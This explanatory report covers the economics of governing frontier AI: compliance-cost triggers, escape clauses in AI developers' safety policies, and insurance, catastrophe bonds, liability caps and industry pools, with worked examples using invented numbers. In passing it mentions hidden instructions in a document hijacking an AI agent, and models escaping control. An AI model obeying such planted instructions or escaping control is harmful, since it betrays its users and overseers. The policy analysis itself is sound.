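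The price cap has gaps. In the sample wording, the price affects only whether the law takes effect, so a later price rise wouldn't suspend it. The cap also excludes the cost of dealing with the results. Suppose the law covers 10 out of 1,000 models. A system with 1% error rates would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 10 more, so about half the flagged models would be outside the law. Human experts would have to sort them, and their fees could far exceed $10,000. Automation also can't shorten a required delay, such as a six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

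O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law might start too late. An AI model could become good at helping people engineer pathogens before any AI system could reliably check for that ability. They expect the prospect of regulation to create a market for compliance tools, which could make the law start sooner. But a large developer that prefers to avoid the law has a reason not to build or sell such a tool.

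Setting a latest start date would solve both problems. The law could take effect when a cheap tool appeared or on January 1, 2029, whichever came first. Developers would lose their guarantee of low costs, but they could no longer delay the law by withholding the tool.

### Release clauses in company policies

Company policies mainly address the risk of losing ground to rivals. A company needs a clause that lets it continue only if it has promised to stop, and METR found in December 2025 that only six of twelve policies contained conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, Magic and NVIDIA for halting development only, and Cohere for neither.

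Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, contains an unusually detailed escape clause. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

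Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is easier to meet than the earlier one, because a company can lose its lead without any rival behaving recklessly.

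Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific. It warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Meta's safety policy has a way out built into its risk thresholds. METR quotes the policy as basing them on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model may not cross the threshold, so Meta wouldn't need to invoke an exception.

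| Policy | What can release the developer | Who decides | Disclosure tied to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with internal safety advice | Public acknowledgment and information supporting the comparison with the rival |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Acknowledgment of the overall risk |
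| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Lack of a significant lead | Anthropic | No separate announcement reported, but Anthropic publishes risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organizations not adopting similar protocols | Google DeepMind | None stated in the clause |
| Meta, as METR quotes it | The danger no longer being unique to Meta's model | Meta | None stated in the definition |

All twelve policies also provide for updates, so a developer can rewrite a promise instead of using an exception. California and New York both require a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. But neither state requires outside approval, and publishing a justification may cost much less than a pause.

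The state laws may also encourage broad release clauses, because a developer that makes a strict promise with no exception takes a greater legal risk. A developer that writes a broad exception into its framework can use it later without risking a penalty or publishing a revision.

### Why an escape clause has to be costly

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a similar problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, two governments repeatedly choose whether to keep trade barriers low, while domestic pressure for protection rises and falls unpredictably. An escape clause lets a government raise its barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty, then return to the agreement.

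If governments give up nothing to use an escape clause, they use it so often that the agreement achieves little. If they must give up too much, a government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement instead. Requiring something between these extremes preserves the agreement through bad periods, because governments use the clause only under severe pressure.

Suppose a developer in a shared safety regime could gain $10 million by relaxing its safeguards in a normal quarter, but $200 million in a rare quarter when a rival threatens its biggest product. Leaving the regime permanently would cost it $150 million in lost future cooperation. (The numbers are invented.)

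| Cost of using the clause | Normal quarter | Rare bad quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Relaxes its safeguards | Relaxes its safeguards |
| $50 million | Complies | Relaxes its safeguards, then returns |
| $180 million | Complies | Leaves the regime permanently |

If using the clause costs $50 million, the developer gains $150 million from using it in a bad quarter, compared with $50 million from leaving the regime. If the cost is $180 million, the clause gains it only $20 million, so it leaves. Any cost between $10 million and $150 million would keep the developer in the regime and stop it from using the clause in normal quarters.

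By this standard, OpenAI's clause is the strongest in the table. If OpenAI announces weaker safeguards, it could lose customers and invite regulators to investigate, and it must still spend more on safety than the rival. Nobody knows how much OpenAI would lose. If customers don't care, the announcement would do it little harm. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy imposed a similar public burden. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs no exception to continue when it lacks a significant lead, although its risk reports may still expose it to criticism. The Google DeepMind and Meta provisions attach no burden to their use, which makes them closer to free escape in Rosendorff and Milner's terms.

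The comparison with trade is imperfect because political pressure for a tariff often fades, and the government can then lower it again. If a rival publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the condition that let other developers relax their safeguards may never go away. OpenAI's clause has no date for restoring its usual safeguards. A 90-day limit, with a new public explanation for each renewal, would make the clause harder to use and give the company a regular occasion to restore them.

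### How one release can lead to another

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments use escape clauses because of pressure at home. The escape clauses in AI developers' safety policies depend instead on what other developers do, so one company's use of its clause can justify another company using its own.

Suppose company A relaxes its safeguards if any rival does, while B responds only to A and C only to B. A small outsider releases a powerful model without safeguards, so A relaxes its own. B would have ignored the outsider, but it follows A, and C then follows B. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's would slow the decline, but the least careful developer would still set the minimum for everyone.

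A clause is also more likely to be triggered when more rivals can trigger it. If each rival has an independent 10% chance per year of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one of eleven rivals does so within a year is 69%. If only the three closest rivals count, the chance is 27%.

Each developer may also correctly judge that its own release adds little risk, while the total risk grows. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per year of causing severe harm with weak safeguards and a 0.2% chance with strong ones, and that the risks are independent. With five developers, the yearly chance that at least one model causes severe harm is about 2.8% if one developer has weak safeguards and 9.6% if all five do.

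That assumption is the main weakness of the calculation. If criminals can already download a rival's model and use it to break into computers, weakening the safeguards on an equally capable model may add little danger. This reasoning applies less to accidents, because each developer's model could escape control in its own way. A release clause could therefore let developers weaken safeguards against misuse that a rival's model already makes possible, but still require safeguards against loss of control.

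### The argument against stopping alone

Developers reply that one company can't make the industry safer by stopping development on its own. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its earlier commitment to pause. If a careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace of development. The careful developer may also lose the revenue and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research. On this view, a release clause keeps careful companies among the leading developers.

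The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and don't depend on copying the leader. The length of the pause also matters. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while its competitors could continue, which suggests that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks without serious harm to its competitive position. Those pauses are much weaker evidence about whether it could stop for six months.

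Every developer, including the less careful ones, can make the same argument. If each company believes it is more careful than its rivals, none of them will stop, even if all would prefer a joint pause. Release clauses don't solve that problem, because they specify when each developer may continue but don't require the others to slow down.

The argument also supports avoiding a halt much more strongly than it supports dropping other safeguards. OpenAI's new safety monitoring is expensive, but the company can still compete while doing it. A narrower release clause could let a developer keep training when a rival refuses to stop, but still require it to monitor its models and protect them from theft.

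## Which of a developer's costs can insurance cover?

Insurance moves part of a developer's possible loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium, but unlike a release clause, it does not reduce what the developer has to do. Most of the insurance that AI developers can buy covers harm to other people, whereas the largest surprises of 2026 were delays.

### How a premium replaces an uncertain loss

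Suppose that in any year a developer faces a 10% chance of a $20 million claim from people its models have harmed, and a 1% chance of a $200 million claim. There is a further 1% chance of a $200 million claim because one of its models has knocked out a power grid. (The numbers are invented, and no year brings more than one claim.)

The developer buys a policy with a deductible of $5 million, the part of a claim that the developer pays, and a limit of $50 million, the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion in the policy removes cover for losses caused by failures of critical infrastructure, such as the grid.

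On average, the insurer expects to pay, in millions of dollars,

0.10 × 15 + 0.01 × 50 = 2

a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The rest goes on expenses, capital and profit. At 50%, the premium is $4 million.

| What happens in the year | Chance | Cost without insurance | Cost with insurance |
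|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 88% | Nothing | $4m |
| $20m claim | 10% | $20m | $9m |
| $200m claim, covered cause | 1% | $200m | $154m |
| $200m claim, excluded cause | 1% | $200m | $204m |

Insurance raises the developer's average cost from $6 million to $8 million but cuts the cost of a moderately bad year from $20 million to $9 million. The two worst outcomes remain very expensive. Unlike a price ceiling, which caps what the developer pays, an insurance limit caps what the insurer pays and leaves the developer to pay the rest.

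The premium is also fixed only until the policy comes up for renewal. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism cover largely disappeared. A developer that joined a safety regime while insurance was cheap could find a few years later that the premium had tripled or that no insurer would renew the policy.

### Damages and delays

Liability insurance covers legal claims that people outside the company bring against it. According to Trout, brokers generally expect developers' existing policies to cover most of the AI-related claims seen so far, such as those over copyright or false statements by a chatbot. Many jurisdictions forbid insurers from paying fines.

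When a model fails a safety test, the developer loses the use of its chips, its engineers' time and the revenue from the model it cannot yet release. Liability insurance covers none of these losses, because the failed test gives nobody outside the company a claim.

It is unclear whether anyone sells or has seriously proposed insurance for these losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. But those threats are attacks, malfunctions and misuse, such as hidden instructions in a document that hijack an AI agent, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

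Two existing kinds of cover come fairly close. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as a model's training data goes out of date. Companies also buy business interruption insurance. Anthropic has such cover but warns in its listing documents that losses from war, terrorism or a natural disaster could exceed it, according to a National Law Review article.

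Both products are easier for insurers to offer than insurance against a failed safety test. A company can fail a test by preparing badly, but it can't cause an earthquake. Leung and colleagues list six conditions that make a risk insurable, and a failed test does not easily meet at least three of them: the loss should happen by chance, the insurer should be able to estimate its probability and size, and the insured should not be able to cause it.

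Suppose that failing a test costs a developer $40 million. Careful preparation costs $5 million and cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 20%. Without insurance, the developer prepares, because $5 million of work saves it an average of $12 million. With a policy that pays 90% of the loss, the same work saves the developer only $1.2 million on average, so it doesn't prepare. Taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss is called moral hazard.

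The insurer's expected payment then rises from $7.2 million to $18 million, so the premium has to be at least that much. With this policy, the developer would pay $20 million on average, including its own share of the losses. Preparing carefully and buying no insurance would cost it $13 million on average, so no sensible developer would buy the policy.

Monitoring can make the insurance workable. If the insurer spends $1 million checking the preparation and refuses cover to anyone who skips it, it can charge a premium of $8.2 million. The developer's average cost is then $14 million, which is $1 million more than without insurance, but its worst-case cost falls from $45 million to $17.2 million.

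Checking a claim is harder when the developer also controls the size of the loss. OpenAI decided when to stop its training runs in 2026 and when to restart them. An insurer that paid for each idle day would have had to judge whether the repairs needed that long, using information that mostly belonged to OpenAI.

If a regulator halted every developer, insurers would have a problem because all the claims would arrive at once. Insurers that covered business interruption suffered heavy losses this way during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

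Insurance for failed tests could still help safety by reducing what a developer loses when it fails, which gives it less reason to press its testers for a good result or choose an easy test. An insurer might keep some of that benefit by covering only delays that the developer can't easily cause, for example by paying a fixed sum for each day that a regulator's review runs past its deadline. The insurer would have to deny payment if the developer had submitted an incomplete application.

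### When does insurance reduce harm?

Liability insurance creates moral hazard too, because a developer that pays only part of the damages has less reason to prevent them. Trout asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup that could gain from rules requiring developers to buy insurance. He states that the company did not fund the research, which two nonprofits supported.

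In his framework, insurance can reduce harm only if something was already weakening companies' incentives, so that they took too little care, and insurers are well placed to correct it. Being insured gives companies less reason to be careful, which is known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more, making safeguards a condition of cover and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. They can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm when these measures outweigh the effect of moral hazard.

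Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether insurance reduces risk. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. They were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to people who would refuse monitoring. Studies of pollution suggest that insurance sometimes makes small, frequent leaks worse but reduces catastrophic ones. Trout's explanation is that an insurer facing one enormous loss has a strong reason to inspect the site, whereas inspecting thousands of small customers costs too much.

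The best-known reason companies take too little care is that they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they could cause. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it.

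If the law required insurance for the full $20 billion and the premium matched the risk, the safeguard would cut the premium from $200 million to $100 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard. With a $2 billion policy, the safeguard would save the developer only $10 million in premiums and another $10 million in expected losses above the limit, far less than its cost. The insurer would then have to make the safeguard a condition of cover, because the lower premium alone wouldn't persuade the developer to buy it.

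Studies of environmental accidents find that firms take less care when their assets are limited, and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the biggest AI companies. He puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at $20 billion, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a loss of that size. In 2025 he thought such a loss could bankrupt most AI startups, but he was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

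Anthropic has since become much richer. It had about $131 billion on hand at its listing, along with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A $20 billion judgment alone would no longer exhaust its funds. But insurers who specialize in AI say the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. At the top of that range, even very rich companies could be judgment-proof.

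Trout gives more weight to other reasons developers take too little care. Safety research helps rivals that didn't pay for it, so each developer does too little. Developers race for market share, and an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Startup founders tend to be overconfident, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A company may also expect the government to rescue it. An insurer that covers several developers would have money at risk in all of them, so it would have a reason to pay for research they could share.

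### The case for a narrow mandate

Trout expects little benefit from a law that makes many AI companies buy modest policies covering every kind of harm. If the required coverage were about $100 million, insurers would compete for customers, put little work into estimating the risk and wait to learn more from claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. The largest companies would meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive moves money between two parts of the same group and brings in no outsider who might object to the parent's plans.

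He proposes a mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each policy would have a limit of around $2 billion or more and could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Pure captives would not qualify, and every insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. An insurer with that much at stake would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and try to prevent it, rather than wait for claims.

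Ordinary insurers would probably not offer these policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might sell coverage with limits of a few hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the limit per year, and that the market would fail much above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that they own, and to threaten to make insurance companies create a joint pool if the developers don't form one.

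At 6–10% of the cover per year, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. The AI company Cohere probably could not have in May 2025, when its annualized revenue was about $100 million. Trout suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the required cover could grow with their activity.

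The mandated insurance protects the developer against losses that ordinary policies exclude, but the premium is a new compliance cost, and the developer still pays any damages above the limit. The insurer can also demand new tests or safeguards at each renewal, which brings back some of the uncertainty about compliance.

A single insurer for the whole industry could also resist higher standards. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company against the usual practice in its industry. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, developers that lack it may look negligent, and an insurer that covers all of them would pay more claims. Trout acknowledges this problem and favors strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals. His mandate therefore depends on a change in liability law.

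No insurer can cover extinction, as Trout accepts. He argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make existential ones less likely, if the two have similar causes.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on the history of insurance against hacking. As Trout reports their argument, cyber insurers have struggled to measure how well each customer protects itself, and they price mainly by facts they can easily check, such as a company's size and sector. AI insurers would have the same difficulty with a technology that changes even faster, and would probably fill their policies with exclusions.

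A premium based on size gives a developer no reward for making its models safer. If two companies earn the same revenue and pay the same premium, the one that spends less on safety keeps more of its revenue until something goes wrong.

Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers can make security worse. After a breach, an insurer may bring in lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential, which lowers the legal bill but stops other companies from learning what happened. Keeping findings confidential would be especially harmful in a safety regime that depends on testing. Test reports can count against a developer in court, so an insurer that pays the damages has a reason to want fewer reports.

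Trout replies that insurers don't need precise prices to be useful. They can refuse cover unless a customer adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. An imprecise premium can also discourage companies from deploying models too quickly or too widely, even if it doesn't make each deployment safer. He adds that government agencies would struggle to measure the same risks, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies.

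He also points out that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. This is good evidence that cyber insurers can stay solvent but weak evidence that they prevent attacks, because small limits and wide exclusions would also keep payouts low.

Both sides expect ordinary insurers, left alone, to do little about AI catastrophes. Trout thinks a specialized insurer with billions at stake would behave differently, but this is untested because no such insurer exists for AI yet.

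### What developers could buy in late 2026

Munich Re offers the largest AI-specific cover in Hindustan Times' report, up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can pay for it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A $50 million policy would cover 0.25% of a $20 billion loss.

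Older policies provide some protection by accident. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policies neither promise to cover AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers have started to remove this cover. In January 2026, standard wording became available that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI when they write a business's general liability policy, according to a National Law Review article. The excluded harms include injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that may apply to almost any use of AI.

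By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, so the count indicates how widely they are preparing to withdraw cover rather than how many customers have lost it. The broker Marsh has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if the insurers impose AI exclusions.

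New AI insurance policies may not fill the gap. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, which suits a company that buys one chatbot better than a developer whose customers use its models for many purposes. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which, read literally, would exclude every frontier model.

Anthropic filed its listing documents publicly on October 26, 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The warning would be weak evidence on its own, because companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, but it is consistent with Lewin-Smith's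 account and with Trout's estimate of what the market can bear.

Small policies can still show regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted part of it. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it.

Insurance can also discourage honesty inside a company. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on internal controls. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. Executives might then act on such reports more quickly, but they might also prefer that staff not put them in writing.

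### Catastrophe bonds and layers of cover

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer AI insurance policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers, and a few work for AI developers. For the largest risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

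Companies usually build up large amounts of insurance in layers, each of which starts to pay where the one below it stops. The table uses invented amounts to show how such layers might divide a $20 billion loss.

| Layer | Part of the loss it covers | Share of a $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deductible | First $50 million | 0.25% |
| Ordinary insurers | $50 million to $500 million | 2.25% |
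| Mutual | $500 million to $2 billion | 7.5% |
| Catastrophe bond | $2 billion to $3 billion | 5% |
| Developer again, then victims or the government | Above $3 billion | 85% |

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors instead of insurers. The investors put the full amount, here $1 billion, into a protected account and receive interest plus a premium. If the specified disaster happens before the bond expires, some or all of the money pays for the losses. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is already in the account, the developer doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent after a catastrophe. Trout notes that Alphabet has used such bonds for earthquake risk.

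The event that triggers payment is hard to define. The bond could pay once the developer's own legal losses passed $2 billion. The cover would then closely match the loss, but the lawsuits could take years, and the investors' money would have to stay in the account until the lawsuits ended. The developer would also have less reason to fight claims once its losses passed that amount.

A bond could instead pay when insured AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total. A single developer would have less influence over that total, but the losses would be hard to count while most of them fall under policies that don't mention AI. Counting them would be easier with the shared database of AI incidents that Trout and colleagues want insurers to build.

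The fastest bonds pay automatically when a measurement, such as an earthquake's magnitude, passes a set threshold. An AI bond could pay if a major model were unavailable for 72 hours. But the operator could trigger the payout by switching the model off, so the contract would have to exclude deliberate shutdowns, including those made for safety. No comparable measurement exists for an epidemic that someone started with help from an AI model. Investigators might need years to find out whether a model had helped, and which one.

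Shared models create a further problem for every layer. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the risks are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and $40 million covers the claims in all but about one year in 300. If all 100 companies rely on the same model and it fails them all at once, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but in one year in 100 it owes $1 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments.

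Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake rarely affects the rest of their savings, but an AI catastrophe probably would. Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it caused a wider slowdown. Investors would lose money on the bond and their shares at the same time, so they would demand a higher return than on a bond covering an equally likely earthquake.

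## What do liability caps and shared compensation pools change?

Private insurance covers far less than the largest losses an AI model could cause. The American nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a reactor meltdown in full and power companies did not want to build reactors without cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act now requires operators to buy insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident and limits what they owe in total. Several proposals for limiting AI developers' liability borrow from it.

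### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage to the public from a nuclear accident, and the nuclear industry as a whole pays up to about $13 billion more, according to Trout and colleagues. They take these figures from a 2021 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which adjusts the industry's share for inflation, so that share is larger today.

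Operators pay nothing toward the second layer until an accident exhausts the first, and then they owe a charge for every reactor they own. Split across about 95 reactors, the layer's $13 billion comes to roughly $137 million each. If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million and operators would pay about $47 million per reactor, even for reactors on the other side of the country.

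The two layers together also set the limit on liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a cap limits compensation but not the harm an accident can do. The Act does not commit the government to a stated sum for a commercial reactor, though Trout and colleagues describe the government as a third layer. Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary. After a $50 billion accident, victims would have a legal claim to about $13.5 billion and would have to ask Congress for the rest.

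### Is the cap a subsidy?

An operator that does not have to pay for the worst accidents saves money at someone else's expense. How much it saves depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody can measure well. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, with $86.5 billion of that above the cap. The operator's expected saving per reactor is $8.65 million a year if the annual chance of an accident at each reactor is one in 10,000, but only $86,500 if it is one in a million.

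We can't tell from experience which figure is closer. Even at the higher rate, there is about a 61% chance of no such accident in 5,000 years of reactor operation. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net revenue, but we would expect the same from underpriced insurance against a disaster that has not happened yet.

A second dispute is about what to compare the cap with. If the alternative is an operator that pays for all the damage, the whole $86.5 billion is a subsidy. But an operator with $5 billion in assets and no insurance could not have paid more than $5 billion. Compared with that outcome, its victims gain $8.5 billion from the Act, and the operator gives up nothing it would otherwise have kept. The same comparison matters for AI, where some developers have far more than $5 billion in assets and others far less.

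### Why reactor operators watch one another

The shared charge gives each operator a direct but small stake in other companies' plants, about 1% of the second layer for each reactor it runs. Operators also share a reputation, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

Two insurers have built on these common interests. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, faces no competition in covering claims from the public. Its specialist engineers regularly inspect plants, and it shares their reports and recommendations with operators, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. An insurer with competitors might hesitate to do this because rivals could copy its advice, or customers could leave for an insurer that asked less of them.

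Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual that covers the utilities' own losses. Its members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which does its own inspections and spreads good practice. One utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer then lost their jobs.

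Trout reports that commentators have found the institute very effective, but how much the shared charge contributed is unclear. Operators had faced a charge of this kind since 1975, but founded the institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Trout credits peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. An AI pool that copied the charge but not the inspections would probably get little of the benefit.

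### The terrorism backstop

Before the September 11 attacks, insurers covered terrorism without pricing it properly. The attacks destroyed property worth about $42 billion in 2026 dollars, and insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, and Trout and colleagues report that its loss grounded commercial aviation and halted major construction projects.

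The federal government brought insurers back with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. After a large attack, insurers pay the first part of their losses and the government pays most of the rest. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy, unlike Price-Anderson, and cite evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful.

They would prefer an AI backstop in which the industry pays first. A government that promises in advance to cover the largest losses can ask for security measures, transparency or premiums in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. Without such a promise, it might still have to rescue victims and companies after a disaster, but would have lost the chance to set conditions.

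In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether public money should support private AI risk at all. Governments have helped cover harm from vaccines, but vaccination clearly provides a public good, and it is less obvious that a commercial AI model does.

### A liability cap for AI catastrophes

Trout proposes special liability rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

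For these events, developers would be strictly liable, however careful they had been. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a company that had deployed the model. This reduces litigation and keeps one accident from triggering several companies' policies, which lets insurers commit more money to covering the developer. Trout and colleagues add that under such rules the developer can usually still seek repayment from others in the supply chain.

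Trout would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to buy insurance. He argues that the cap need not weaken deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. If lawmakers set the cap well above that limit and require insurance, more money is at stake than an uninsured company could pay.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard would halve that chance, which is worth $50 million a year to society. The table shows what it is worth to the developer. (The numbers are invented, and the insured case assumes a premium that exactly matches the risk.)

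| Rule | Paid to victims | Left unpaid | Yearly value of the safeguard to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no compulsory insurance | $30bn | $70bn | $15m |
| $10bn cap, no compulsory insurance | $10bn | $90bn | $5m |
| $60bn cap, no compulsory insurance | $30bn | $70bn | $15m |
| $60bn cap, insurance for the full amount | $60bn | $40bn | $30m |

A $60 billion cap by itself changes nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt before paying that much. With a $10 billion cap, victims receive $20 billion less, the developer keeps that money, and its incentive to buy the safeguard falls by two-thirds. The last row is the best for victims and for safety because of the insurance. The cap helps only by making the risk small enough for someone to insure.

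This argument has become harder to apply since 2024 because the leading developers have grown rich. If lawmakers copied Price-Anderson, they would set the cap at the available insurance, which Trout later put at no more than $20 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion at its listing, so this cap would excuse it from up to $111 billion of damages that it could have paid. For a developer this rich, lawmakers would have to set the cap far above the insurance requirement. A small developer with few assets could have both at the same level, and its victims would be better off than under ordinary liability.

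Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks they would probably run out of useful ways to spend on safety and do less AI development instead, though he gives no estimate to support this. Less development may not always be a loss. If a developer drops a project because it would have to pay for the expected harm, the project may not have been worth its risk. But much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than the developer, which Trout gives as a reason to keep premiums affordable.

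The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would instead increase developers' liability. As Trout and colleagues describe his proposal, courts would award larger punitive damages after a near miss to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked. If an incident had carried a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A large developer could pay that, but not the full $1 trillion. Some proposals would limit or ban punitive damages to make AI liability easier to insure, but that would remove one of the few ways to charge developers for risking harm too large to compensate.

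### Can a handful of developers share the bill?

A pool can raise more money than one company's insurance. The proposals for AI take two main forms. Under B. G. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), as Trout and colleagues summarize it, the rest of the industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. Trout and colleagues suggest a not-for-profit mutual for frontier developers. It would coordinate good practice and pay for safety research.

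The order in which developers pay affects how careful each one is. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets causes $50 billion of damage. Under Friedman's approach, it loses everything, and four other developers pay $5 billion each. The developer at fault has as much reason to prevent the accident as it would without the pool. If all five instead split the damage equally from the first dollar, the developer at fault would pay only $10 billion.

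Price-Anderson comes closer to equal sharing, since the operator at fault pays the same second-layer charge per reactor as every other operator. But operators also have a strong reason to be careful whatever the liability rules, because a meltdown would destroy their reactor. AI developers lack that reason, since they would still have their model after it helped someone commit an attack.

A pool of three to six AI developers would have to charge each member far more than a pool of 95 reactors does. A $13 billion layer would cost five developers $2.6 billion each, or $3.25 billion each if the one responsible could not pay. Equal charges suit reactors, which are fairly similar, but would ruin a small AI company. A pool could instead charge by revenue or training compute, although neither measures danger well.

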